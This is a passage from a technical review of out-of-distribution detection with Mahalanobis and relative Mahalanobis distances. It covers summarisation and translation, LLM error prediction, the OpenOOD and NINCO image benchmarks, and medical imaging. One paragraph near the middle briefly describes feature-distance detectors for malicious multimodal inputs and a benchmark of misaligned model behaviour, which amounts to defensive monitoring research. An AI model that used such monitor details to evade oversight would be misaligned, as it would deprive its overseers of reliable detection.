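### Can one Gaussian describe all texts?

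The text version of RMD describes all in-domain texts with a single mean and covariance. If sports reports and political news form separate clusters, one Gaussian also covers the empty space between them, and an out-of-domain text that falls there looks in-domain. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) made this objection to the Mahalanobis distance in *RAINPROOF* and found that the features of a text generator do not have the single peak that the distance assumes.

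Their own detectors use the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens instead of features. The best of them reached an AUROC of 95% on inputs in the wrong language, 86% on changes of subject area in translation and 86% on unfamiliar dialogues, while the plain Mahalanobis distance reached 92%, 78% and 84%. On BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model, with German as the foreign language, the corresponding figures were 71% and 66%. These comparisons did not include RMD, but the objection also applies to it, since its background is a single Gaussian fitted to even more varied text.

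Ren and colleagues also compared RMD and plain MD with a nearest-neighbour detector, which makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It did worse than both in nine of ten comparisons on the summarisation sets. The exception was CNN/DailyMail inputs, where it reached 88.7% and RMD 82.8%. The test may understate how well this method can perform, because it used the distance to the 1,000th nearest training example, a setting borrowed from work on images. If the detector used the same 10,000 articles as the Gaussians, those 1,000 neighbours would be a tenth of the data, which would blur small clusters.

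Hofmann and colleagues found a different weakness, which comes from averaging over tokens. In their toy example, every text has two tokens, which lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in familiar texts and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in foreign ones. Both kinds of text have averages near (0, 0), so the Mahalanobis distance cannot separate them. A background Gaussian would not help, since it uses the same averages.

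The AP-OOD detector learns a weighting of the tokens. Without any outside data, it raised the AUROC on CNN/DailyMail inputs from MD's 69.0% to 97.5%. RMD had reached 82.8% with outside data in 2022. When both methods were given outside examples, from a few up to 10,000, AP-OOD was ahead of RMD at every number tested. At least for this model, better features thus helped more than subtracting the background.

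### Deciding when to abstain

An operator usually wants to withhold bad outputs, whether or not the input was out-of-distribution. Ren and colleagues called this selective generation. The system estimates the quality of each output and abstains when the estimate is low.

They combined RMD with perplexity by converting each score into a percentile rank and adding the two ranks. If a text has a higher perplexity than 90% of the others and a higher RMD than 20%, its combined score is 110. The system abstains on the texts with the highest combined scores. A linear regression did about equally well, but it needs some outputs of known quality.

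The table shows how well each score predicted quality, measured by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of text pairs that the score and the quality rating order the same way, minus the share they order oppositely. The quality ratings came from human raters for 100 summaries from each of four datasets, and from BLEURT for the translations. The RMD figures are for outputs in summarisation and inputs in translation. The last row shows separate models built to check quality: an entailment model, which tests whether a summary follows from its article, and COMET for translations.

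| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all sets | Translations, in-domain only | Translations, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| RMD | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Perplexity and RMD | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |
| Separate quality model | 0.337 | 0.381 | 0.184 | 0.336 |

RMD was almost useless for finding bad summaries among BBC articles alone. It became useful when the test mixed several datasets, because average summary quality differed between them and RMD identified the datasets with worse summaries. Perplexity, by contrast, predicted quality among BBC articles but hardly at all among SAMSum conversations, where its correlation with quality was 0.068. The two scores therefore complement each other when the inputs come from several datasets.

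The subtraction contributed nothing to this result for summaries, where plain MD on the outputs had a correlation of 0.384. It mattered more in translation, where MD on the inputs had a correlation of only 0.007. The logistic classifier had a correlation of only 0.213 on summaries, consistent with its poor grading of near and far texts. On translations its correlation was 0.202, slightly above RMD's.

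When the system abstained first on inputs with the worst combined scores, it rejected Reddit stories and conversations early. It kept nearly all BBC and CNN/DailyMail articles until it had rejected about 30% of the inputs. In translation, the system had to abstain on more than 65% of inputs, a rate few operators would accept, before RMD alone selected better outputs than perplexity.

Darrin and colleagues found that filtering by the Mahalanobis distance can lower average translation quality. They set the threshold to reject 20% of familiar sentences. The filter rejected 63% of sentences from unfamiliar subject areas, but the average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, fell from 46.2 to 45.4 over all remaining sentences. The model had translated the sentences from unfamiliar subject areas nearly as well as the familiar ones. On inputs in the wrong language, which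 the model translated very badly, the same kind of filter raised the average from 50.1 to 55.3.

### Predicting wrong answers from large language models

Later tests on large language models mostly concern detecting wrong answers, so they do not directly measure OOD detection. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compared 28 ways of estimating how much to trust an answer. These included MD and RMD, computed from the decoder's averaged features, with C4 as the suggested background.

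Their metric, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a system rejects its most doubtful answers first. Random rejection gives 0 and perfect ordering gives 1, while a negative value means the system tends to reject the better answers first. Each figure in the table is an average over either four question-answering datasets or one summarisation and two translation datasets.

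| Model and task | MD | RMD | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable LM 2 12B, questions | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B, questions | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Stable LM 2 12B, summaries and translations | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B, summaries and translations | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Neither distance did much better than random rejection in 2024, except on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. The model's own probability for its answer beat both distances, even on GSM8k, where it had a PRR of 0.35 with Stable LM and 0.47 with Mistral, compared with 0.29 and 0.39 for RMD. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduced the software, had already reported values near or below zero for both distances on most tasks.

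These results are consistent with the high AUROCs of 2022. Vashurin and colleagues fitted the in-domain Gaussian to training examples from the same dataset as the test questions, so few inputs were out-of-domain. A model can easily give a wrong answer to an ordinary question, and RMD's correlation of 0.053 among BBC summaries had already shown how little it helps when inputs are in-domain.

Poorly estimated Gaussians may also have contributed. The benchmark set aside 1,000 training examples per dataset for methods of this kind, but Mistral 7B computes 4,096 features, so a covariance matrix estimated from those examples has no inverse.

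An experiment on recognising users' requests shows how much this can harm detection. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Amazon researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, on five examples per type of request. With a covariance matrix estimated from only 60 examples, the MD score detected out-of-domain requests in the ROSTD dataset with an AUROC of 85.0%. When they kept the same network but estimated the covariance from about 30,000 examples, AUROC rose to 98.9%, which shows that the features already contained the information needed for detection.

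Since 30,000 examples are rarely available in practice, they mixed the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix. With five examples per request type, this raised the result on ROSTD from 85.1% to 94.4%, about level with the energy score at 93.9%. On CLINC, which has 150 request types and therefore 750 examples even at five each, the result rose only from 94.3% to 94.8%, and there was no gain with ten examples per type. They did not test RMD, so it is unknown how much of the error the subtraction would have cancelled.

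### Distances for individual tokens

In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tried to make the distances useful for predicting errors. They confirmed that MD and RMD, computed on averaged features from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, were mostly no better than random rejection. They then changed the method in three ways.

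First, they computed a distance for every token of the answer and averaged the distances instead of the features. Second, they fitted the main Gaussian only to tokens from good answers, which raised PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the datasets. They fitted RMD's background Gaussian to all the tokens the model generated for prompts from a general collection. Third, they averaged the distances at each layer and trained a linear regression to predict answer quality from these averages.

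The following averages, calculated from their results for Llama, cover sixteen combinations of dataset and quality measure.

| Score | Mean PRR |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.22 |
| Regression on token-level MD | 0.30 |
| Regression on token-level RMD | 0.35 |
| Regression on token-level MD and answer probability | 0.38 |
| Regression on token-level RMD and answer probability | 0.41 |

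Without the answer probability, RMD did better than MD in twelve of the sixteen cases. With it, MD had a slightly better average rank, and most of RMD's lead in the table comes from one dataset of science questions, where RMD's PRR was 0.54 and MD's was 0.18. Vazhentsev and colleagues' claim that RMD consistently improved every variant is therefore too strong for the version with answer probability.

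The regression is trained on answers marked for quality, so it can treat a large distance as a sign of a good answer if that fits the training answers. It is therefore a trained error predictor with RMD as an input, and its success is not evidence that unfamiliarity alone predicts errors. It also transferred imperfectly. When it was trained on other datasets and tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the score for the version with RMD and answer probability fell from 0.35 to 0.12, below the 0.28 for answer probability alone. Another way of combining the two scores did better, with 0.28 on TruthfulQA and the best average rank over five datasets.

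The method added 5 to 8% to the model's response time, whereas methods that generate and compare several answers added 315 to 700%. Vazhentsev and colleagues did not test models with more than 9 billion parameters.

More recent detectors compare an input with two kinds of data chosen to be opposites. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes one for models that process images and text, which measures whether an input's features lie closer to those of harmless or of malicious inputs. Another uses a contrastive Mahalanobis score to detect hallucinations, which are false or invented statements by the model. Like RMD, these scores subtract one distance from another, but their second Gaussian represents the inputs or outputs the detector should catch. *Revisiting JBShield* also cites a benchmark of seven kinds of misaligned behaviour, in which the plain Mahalanobis distance on a model's internal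 features was the strongest baseline overall.

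## Natural-image benchmarks since 2023

In 2021, Ren and colleagues tested RMD on only two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and published no far-OOD results. From 2023 on, larger benchmarks compared it with many other scores on more datasets and networks. RMD beat MD by a wide margin on most networks, on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Its lead over simple scores computed from the classifier's output was much smaller.

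### The design of OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues looked at the test settings of more than 100 papers on OOD detection and found no consistent choice of datasets. Some researchers had also tuned their detectors on the OOD images used in the final test, which makes results look better than they are.

OpenOOD v1.5 prescribes four in-distribution sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K (the usual ImageNet with 1,000 classes) and ImageNet-200, a subset with 200 classes that is cheaper to train on. The OOD test sets for three of them are:

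| Training data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Places365 contains scenes, and OpenImage-O contains varied photographs. SSB-hard contains ImageNet classes outside the 1,000 known ones, selected by their distance from the known classes in a dictionary of word meanings.

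The benchmark supplies separate in-distribution and OOD validation images for tuning, and the classes in the OOD validation images do not appear in the OOD test sets. Each detector runs with the settings that give the best AUROC on the validation images. RMD and the basic MD score have no settings to tune, so the OOD validation images help only the other detectors.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network with 512 features, three times on each of the three smaller datasets. For ImageNet-1K, they used publicly available versions of a ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T.

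### Results with convolutional networks

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the test sets in each group.

| Training data, network | Near: MD | Near: RMD | Near: softmax | Far: MD | Far: RMD | Far: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.2% | 89.8% | 88.0% | 89.7% | 92.2% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 58.7% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 69.4% | 82.9% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 61.9% | 82.6% | 83.3% | 74.7% | 88.1% | 90.1% |
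| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 55.4% | 77.0% | 76.0% | 74.3% | 86.4% | 85.2% |

RMD beat MD in all eight comparisons. On the three datasets with 100 or more classes, the gain was about 21 points for near-OOD images and 12 to 14 points for far-OOD images. But MD had done very badly on those datasets, and RMD's near-OOD results were within about two points of the softmax baseline on every dataset. On ImageNet-200, RMD scored below the baseline on both near- and far-OOD images. The extended detector of Lee and colleagues, which combines several layers, did even worse than basic MD, with near-OOD AUROCs below 50% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K.

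None of the 20 scores that work on an ordinary trained classifier was best everywhere. RMD had the highest far-OOD result on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, thirteen scores did better than RMD on far-OOD images, led by ASH, which sets most of a network's late activations to zero. ASH reached 95.7% on ImageNet-1K, compared with 86.4% for RMD, but ASH reached only 78.5% on CIFAR-10.

RMD was more consistent on near-OOD images. It averaged 82.4% over the four datasets, second only to softmax with temperature scaling, at 82.5%. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's outputs by a constant before the softmax and doesn't need class means or covariance matrices.

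Changing the training helped more on the small datasets. Training a network to also predict how an image had been rotated gave a near-OOD AUROC of 92.7% on CIFAR-10, but only 76.4% on CIFAR-100. Training with outlier examples gave 88.3% on CIFAR-100, eight points above RMD, but those outliers resembled one of the two near-OOD test sets. On ImageNet-1K, no training method without outliers beat RMD on near-OOD images.

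### Far-OOD images and the discarded directions

Linderman and colleagues reran both scores in 2025, using the ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR and a ViT-B/16 for ImageNet-1K. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs, including those for the group's Dirichlet process mixture models.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 85.41% / 90.15% | 58.86% / 69.29% | 78.97% / 92.57% |
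| RMD | 89.83% / 92.42% | 80.17% / 82.97% | 80.03% / 92.59% |
| Mixture, one shared covariance | 89.83% / 92.42% | 80.17% / 82.98% | 79.28% / 92.70% |
| Mixture, full covariance per class | 90.63% / 93.50% | 79.22% / 81.20% | 70.66% / 86.31% |
| Mixture, variances per class | 89.14% / 90.86% | 79.22% / 82.88% | 80.60% / 90.85% |
| Mixture, variances per class with a common factor | 88.30% / 90.70% | 78.05% / 79.29% | 80.98% / 90.72% |

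RMD beat MD on all six test sets for CIFAR-10 and all six for CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10, it reached 92.3% on house numbers, compared with 90.2% for MD. The far-OOD gains for CIFAR-10 are surprising because, with ten classes, RMD uses at most nine of the 512 directions.

Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the low-variance directions were enough to detect house numbers in their own ResNet. In this ResNet-18, however, the nine class-separating directions are evidently enough on their own, and the other directions add more noise than evidence. Other networks can give a different result. In tests by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, MD's best far-OOD result for CIFAR-10 was better than RMD's.

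RMD also varied less than MD between training runs on CIFAR-10. Across the three runs by Zhang and colleagues, the standard deviation of near-OOD AUROC was 2.4 points for MD and 0.3 for RMD. On CIFAR-100 both scores were equally stable, so MD's poor result there was not due to an unlucky run.

The size of RMD's gain over MD depends heavily on how badly MD does. With CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, Ren and colleagues measured a gain of 6 points in 2021 using a Wide ResNet. Linderman and colleagues, using their ResNet-18, measured 55.9% for MD and 77.8% for RMD, a gain of 22 points, even though RMD itself scored lower than in 2021. The softmax baseline scored slightly higher than RMD on this pair, at 78.7%.

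### Vision transformers

On ImageNet-1K, the gap between MD and RMD nearly disappears with a transformer. In the rerun, RMD led by 1.3 points on SSB-hard and 0.8 on NINCO, and the two differed by at most 0.1 points on all three far-OOD sets. Zhang and colleagues had obtained almost the same figures with ViT-B/16. In their results, MD scored 79.0% and RMD 80.1% on near-OOD images, and both scored 92.6% on far-OOD images.

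Zhang and colleagues observed that RMD works much better with transformers than with ResNets. MD improved far more, with its near-OOD AUROC rising by 24 points from the ResNet-50 to the ViT, while RMD's rose by 3. One possible reason is that the subtraction must discard about half of the ResNet-50's feature directions but can keep all of the ViT's.

Some other scores did much worse with the transformer. ASH, the best score for the ResNet-50, fell to 53.2% on near-OOD images and 51.6% on far-OOD images with the ViT, little better than chance. Zhang and colleagues suspected that most scores suit convolutional networks because researchers designed them for such networks.

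When Zhang and colleagues published their leaderboard, RMD with ViT-B/16 ranked second for near-OOD detection on ImageNet-1K. MD with the same network ranked fifth, and RMD with Swin-T ranked seventh, at 78.1%. ASH ranked first, at 82.2%, using a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each training image. AugMix raised ASH's result by 4 points without changing how ASH computes its detection score.

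The comparison with softmax is closer than the main results of Linderman and colleagues suggest. For the softmax baselines, they trained a new linear classifier on the ViT's features. In the main comparison, they rescaled and rotated the features before training this classifier, and softmax with a temperature of 1,000 reached 77.3% on near-OOD images and 88.6% on far-OOD images.

Their appendix also gives results for the original features, where the same baseline reached 79.98% and 91.95%, compared with 79.98% and 92.50% for RMD. With this network, RMD therefore had no advantage on near-OOD images over a score that uses only the classifier's outputs.

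Better features may matter more than the choice of score. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of DINOv2, a transformer that learned from images without labels. Using only scores based on the classifier's outputs, this model detected both near-OOD and far-OOD images better than a ViT of the same size trained with ImageNet labels.

### A separate covariance for each class

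RMD assumes that all classes share one covariance matrix. A mixture model with a full covariance matrix for each class did better than RMD on all six test sets for CIFAR-10, by about one point on average. It did worse than RMD on CIFAR-100 and scored more than nine points lower on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K.

The amount of data per class probably explains much of this pattern. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, about ten for each of the 512 features. CIFAR-100 has only 500 per class, fewer than one per feature. ImageNet-1K has about 1,200 images per class for 768 features. When Linderman and colleagues varied the number of ImageNet features, the model's detection performance stopped improving at about 128 dimensions.

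The two simpler versions, which estimate only variances, outperformed RMD on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. The better of the two scored 1.7 points higher than RMD on SSB-hard and 0.2 higher on NINCO, but 3.4 points lower on Textures.

Even this small advantage depended on how Linderman and colleagues prepared the features. A model that uses only variances ignores correlations, so its result changes with the choice of axes. On the original features, the two versions reached 79.2% and 79.5% on near-OOD images, below RMD's 80.0%. They surpassed RMD only after the features were rotated to align the axes with the within-class covariance. RMD's result barely changed, since rotating or rescaling the features does not alter a Mahalanobis distance.

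### Familiar classes in a different style

The standard tests use in-distribution images that look like the training images. OpenOOD v1.5 also has a "full-spectrum" setting for ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. This setting adds images of the training classes under covariate shift, such as slightly corrupted photographs or objects in an unusual style. A detector should accept these images and still flag new classes.

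On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points, because they tended to flag familiar objects that looked different. With the ResNet-50, the softmax baseline fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. A network trained to classify images first into a broad group and then into a class had the smallest drop, but its AUROC was still only 66.2%.

The ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%, when the test included the added images. Flagging an image that the network would misclassify may be useful in practice, but the benchmark counts this as an error if the image shows a known class.

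In principle, RMD could help in this setting because it ignores style changes that move features only along common directions. With 1,000 classes and a ViT, however, there may be no such directions.

### Test sets that contained known classes

ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so many everyday objects that photographs without any of them are hard to find. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of twelve OOD test sets and counted those that showed an ImageNet-1K class, leaving out unclear cases.

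| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| Textures, without four overlapping categories | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

In some cases, an entire test-set category overlapped with a known class, as "hayfield" in Places does with ImageNet's "hay". In others, an image happened to contain a known object, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

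Supposedly novel images that contain known classes penalise good detectors. A ViT correctly recognised a pole beside an empty desert road and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 missed the pole and rejected the image, which was scored as correct. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with known classes from their Species sample, the ViT's FPR95 fell by 33.2 points with the MD score and by 25.6 with softmax, so the contaminated set had understated MD's advantage over softmax.

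This could lower AUROCs on SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5. For a rough estimate, suppose that 41.6% of its images are really familiar and get the same scores as other familiar images. The AUROC on those images would be 50%, so even a perfect detector would reach only 79% on the whole set. RMD's 72.8% on this set with the ViT would correspond to about 89% on the truly foreign images, and MD's 71.5% to about 87%. The true correction is probably smaller, because an image may still look unfamiliar if the familiar object in it is partly hidden or distant.

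Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet test sets by how well detectors performed on them, so wrongly labelled images may be part of the reason SSB-hard was classed as near-OOD.

### NINCO and 26 networks

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") as a clean test. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, most of them animal and plant species, along with food, household objects and a few scenes. They inspected every image themselves, with a ViT's top five guesses displayed to remind them of the known classes, and left out doubtful cases. They also excluded any class that fitted even one of an ImageNet class's names. For example, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet has a class called "orangutan".

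NINCO's classes were chosen to be varied and difficult, so the dataset is not a random sample of what a deployed system would encounter. FPR95, for which lower is better, was measured separately for each of the 64 classes and then averaged.

The table shows results for seven of the 26 classifiers and the average over all 26. "Relative cosine" compares the direction of an input's features with that of each class mean and applies a softmax to the results. A network with no pre-training was trained only on ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 classes come from the larger ImageNet-21k collection.

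| Network | Pre-training | Softmax | MD | RMD | Relative cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 51.9% | 27.5% | 31.2% | 45.0% |
| ViT-B | none | 69.5% | 60.0% | 57.1% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B | CLIP, OpenAI version | 64.9% | 55.7% | 53.7% | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 47.2% | 49.6% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | none | 64.7% | 65.8% | 60.6% | 58.6% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 300 million web images | 63.2% | 87.4% | 68.7% | 63.7% |
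| ResNet-50 | none | 72.4% | 85.9% | 69.5% | 62.1% |
| Average over 26 networks | | 62.9% | 61.2% | 54.7% | 55.9% |

RMD beat MD on 24 of the 26 networks. It beat softmax on 22, while MD did so on only 15. On average across the networks, RMD accepted fewer foreign images than any of the ten other scores, though its lead over relative cosine was small. These results favour RMD over MD when the score must be chosen without knowing the network.

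The two exceptions were the ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned. MD with the higher-resolution ViT was the best detector in the comparison, followed by RMD with the same network. This agrees with the 2021 experiments, in which MD slightly outperformed RMD when both used fine-tuned ViTs.

High classification accuracy did not guarantee such features. Pre-trained DeiT3, another transformer, was more accurate than the best ViT (86.7% versus 86.0%), but with DeiT3, MD accepted 53.9% of foreign images and RMD accepted 48.8%. Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that the exact type of pre-training matters a great deal.

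Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how much pre-training helped between NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k and those that do not. This suggests that the overlap does not explain why the pre-trained networks did well.

Even with the best network, the higher-resolution ViT, both methods accepted most images from some foreign classes. MD accepted 98% of the images of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often labelled as sea lions, and RMD accepted 97%. For doughnuts, the rates were 84% and 88%. A ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21k labelled 92% of the seal images as fur seals, so a network can learn to distinguish fur seals from sea lions.

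The two scores also differ greatly on individual classes, which the averages don't show. With the pre-trained ConvNeXt-B, MD accepted 92% of the long-tailed silverfish images and RMD accepted 63%. With the ViT, both accepted less than 10%.

### Unit tests with artificial images

Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 "unit tests", each with 400 simple artificial images that any good detector should reject. Some of the images are plain black, white or grey, which a real system might receive when a camera fails or something covers its lens. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

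MD and RMD each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. The feature-based scores were reliable only with the ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the BiT networks and a pre-trained EfficientNetV2. When Bitterwolf and colleagues compared ViT variants using RMD, only the one with ordinary ImageNet-21k pre-training passed every test.

With ConvNeXt-B, MD accepted every black, white and grey image, with or without pre-training, while the softmax baseline rejected them all. With the best ViT, MD also rejected them all. Müller and Hein later linked failures like those with ConvNeXt-B to the length of the feature vectors.

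Scores that ignore this length did much better. The plain cosine score and relative cosine each failed several tests on only 7 of the 26 networks. Relative cosine was also nearly as good as RMD on NINCO, so an engineer who expects blank or corrupted images has reason to prefer relative cosine on many networks.

Passing such tests does not protect a detector from deliberate attacks. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that adversarial changes, small alterations made to mislead a network, can easily defeat existing OOD detectors.

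## Medical images with few classes

Subtracting the background Gaussian usually makes detection worse on medical images. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) used three medical tasks with two to seven classes to compare 24 detectors that need no retraining. RMD had a lower AUROC than MD on 22 of the 25 test sets, a higher AUROC on two and the same AUROC on one. Its average near-OOD AUROC was 63.88%, compared with 78.61% for MD.

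### Cells, surgical instruments and brain scans

The first task is to sort small crops from microscope slides of tumour tissue into three classes: dividing cells, cells that only look as if they are dividing, and other tissue. The second is to identify the instrument in video frames from gallbladder operations. Its seven classes are the six instruments with enough training images and frames without an instrument. The third is to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people using T1-weighted MRI, a common type of brain scan.

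The test sets for each task fall into three groups:

| Task | Covariate shift | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | Other slide scanners | Other cancers, in humans and dogs | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
| Surgery | Smoke from burnt tissue | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Brain scans | A withheld scanner, T2-weighted MRI | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans | MRI scans of the heart and abdomen |

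The CT scans come from the same study as the familiar MRI scans, so the two labels still apply. But Gutbrod and colleagues count them as near-OOD because a classifier trained on MRI is unlikely to work on them.

The next table gives the AUROC of MD first and that of RMD second.

| Task | Classes | Covariate shift | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 3 | 58.60% / 49.46% | 63.21% / 52.23% | 90.91% / 60.68% |
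| Surgery | 7 | 56.04% / 38.22% | 76.48% / 67.73% | 51.47% / 35.49% |
| Brain scans | 2 | 96.31% / 58.00% | 96.15% / 71.69% | 100.00% / 99.89% |

The difference between MD and RMD can determine whether a detector is usable. At the threshold that caught 95% of the scans from the withheld MRI scanner, MD wrongly flagged 22.1% of the familiar scans and RMD wrongly flagged 98.9%. RMD still ranked seventh of the 24 detectors by average near-OOD AUROC, ahead of every score that uses only the classifier's outputs, including the softmax baseline, which averaged 53.19%.

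Each task used a single trained network, and the familiar test sets are small: 251 cell crops, 427 surgical frames and 181 brain scans. The surgical results need particular caution because all the familiar test frames come from one operation that was absent from the training data, while four of the five operations that supplied the smoky test frames were also used for training. A clear frame from a new operation can look less familiar than a smoky frame from a known one, which may be why MD's AUROC on frames with moderate smoke was only 38.25%.

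RMD did worst on the images of bowel polyps, at 24.98%. Nearly all of these images contain no instrument, and the classifier assigned them to the "no instrument" class with higher scores than it gave to familiar frames.

### One, two or six directions

The small number of classes is a plausible cause of RMD's losses. The score depends on at most $K-1$ directions, which is two for the cells, six for the surgical instruments and one for the brain scans. Gutbrod and colleagues did not test this explanation, which is an inference from their results.

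Residual, another detector in the benchmark, provides some support. It uses only the directions along which the training features vary least, and its average near-OOD AUROC was 79.82%, slightly above MD's. If these directions contain little information about the classes, as in Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 network, RMD discards most of the evidence that Residual uses.

RMD detected the heart and abdomen scans almost perfectly with a single direction, which is consistent with the explanation if the foreign inputs lie far out along that direction. Suppose that two equally large classes have their means at −2 and +2 on the surviving axis, in units of the within-class standard deviation, so that $\gamma=4$. An input at a class mean has an RMD score of −0.8. An input at +10 has a score of $8^2-10^2/5=44$ and is easy to detect. An input that differs from a class mean only along the other axes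 still scores −0.8, however large the difference.

Among the brain scans, RMD reached 99.46% on CT scans, but only 58.88% on strokes and 56.72% on tumours, where MD reached 94.65% and 93.80%. RMD's near-OOD average of 71.69% therefore combines one success with two near-failures. CT scans, hearts and abdomens apparently also stand out along the direction that separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, but strokes and tumours hardly do. The number of classes limits the evidence RMD can use, but doesn't determine whether it can detect a particular kind of input.

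The cell results are harder to explain by the number of directions alone. The softmax probabilities of a three-class network depend only on the differences between its three outputs, so they also depend on only two directions in feature space. The softmax baseline still reached 80.91% on the far-OOD cells, 20 points more than RMD, so two directions can evidently carry a good deal of information about these inputs.

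Scarce data may be part of the problem. The familiar slides yielded 2,328 crops, and setting aside the validation and test slides left roughly 1,850 for training. This is fewer than the 2,048 features the ResNet-50 computes, so the within-class covariance matrix has no inverse. If the software uses a pseudoinverse for both the within-class and background matrices, the score can depend on up to $2(K-1)$ directions, or four with the three classes here. Both matrices are also poorly estimated.

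Gutbrod and colleagues tried to explain a different pattern, that feature-based scores generally did better than scores based on the classifier's outputs on their medical images, and worse on ImageNet. They pointed out that medical images vary less. The standard deviation of pixel intensity was about 0.15 for the cells and the surgical frames, compared with 0.226 for ImageNet. This lower variation and the small number of classes might together produce more compact clusters of features.

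Compact clusters would help MD but do not explain why RMD does so much worse with the same features. The two explanations are compatible, since having few classes could both tighten the clusters and leave RMD with few directions.

### New scanners and new diseases

Much of the evidence RMD loses on these tasks comes from changes in image appearance. Five of the seven near-OOD cell sets combine a new cancer with a different scanner or staining procedure. On these five, MD averaged 65.3% and RMD 50.9%. On the other two, which came from the same institution and scanner as the training data, MD averaged 58.1% and RMD 55.5%.

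RMD's only two wins in the benchmark were on one of those two cell sets and on Cholec80, a collection of frames from other gallbladder operations. Gutbrod and colleagues selected the Cholec80 frames to test for unfamiliar instruments and cropped them to avoid unintended differences in appearance.

MD's high scores on brain scans may also reflect the scans' appearance more than disease. Its AUROC was 92.62% on scans from the withheld scanner, even though these show the same two conditions as the training data. The stroke and tumour scans come from other datasets, so MD could have detected their origin without responding to the strokes or tumours. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, reports the common observation that Mahalanobis-based methods tend to detect changes of context well but changes of meaning poorly.

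Whether a detector should flag images from a new scanner depends on its use. Hospitals often have little training data, partly because of privacy rules, so a classifier may not have been trained on images from a particular scanner and may be less accurate on them without any visible sign. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that detecting such images can be more useful than trying to make the classifier work on all of them, so they test whether a detector can separate covariate-shifted images from those that resemble the training data.

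The full-spectrum setting of Zhang and colleagues instead treats such images as familiar. This suits an application that sorts holiday photographs, which would be useless if it rejected every picture from a new phone. It also suits a hospital that has already checked its classifier on a new scanner and doesn't want an alarm for every scan. RMD's AUROC of 52.09% on the withheld scanner is close to chance, which is a failure in the medical benchmark but would be close to ideal in the full-spectrum setting.

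Earlier layers of the network may be better for detecting scanner changes. The multi-layer detector of Lee and colleagues had the best average near-OOD AUROC, at 96.14%, but it had learned its layer weights from OOD examples. It reached only 71.50% and 73.78% on the two cell sets from the familiar scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues concluded that it relied heavily on covariate shift, which affects simple features such as edges and colours.

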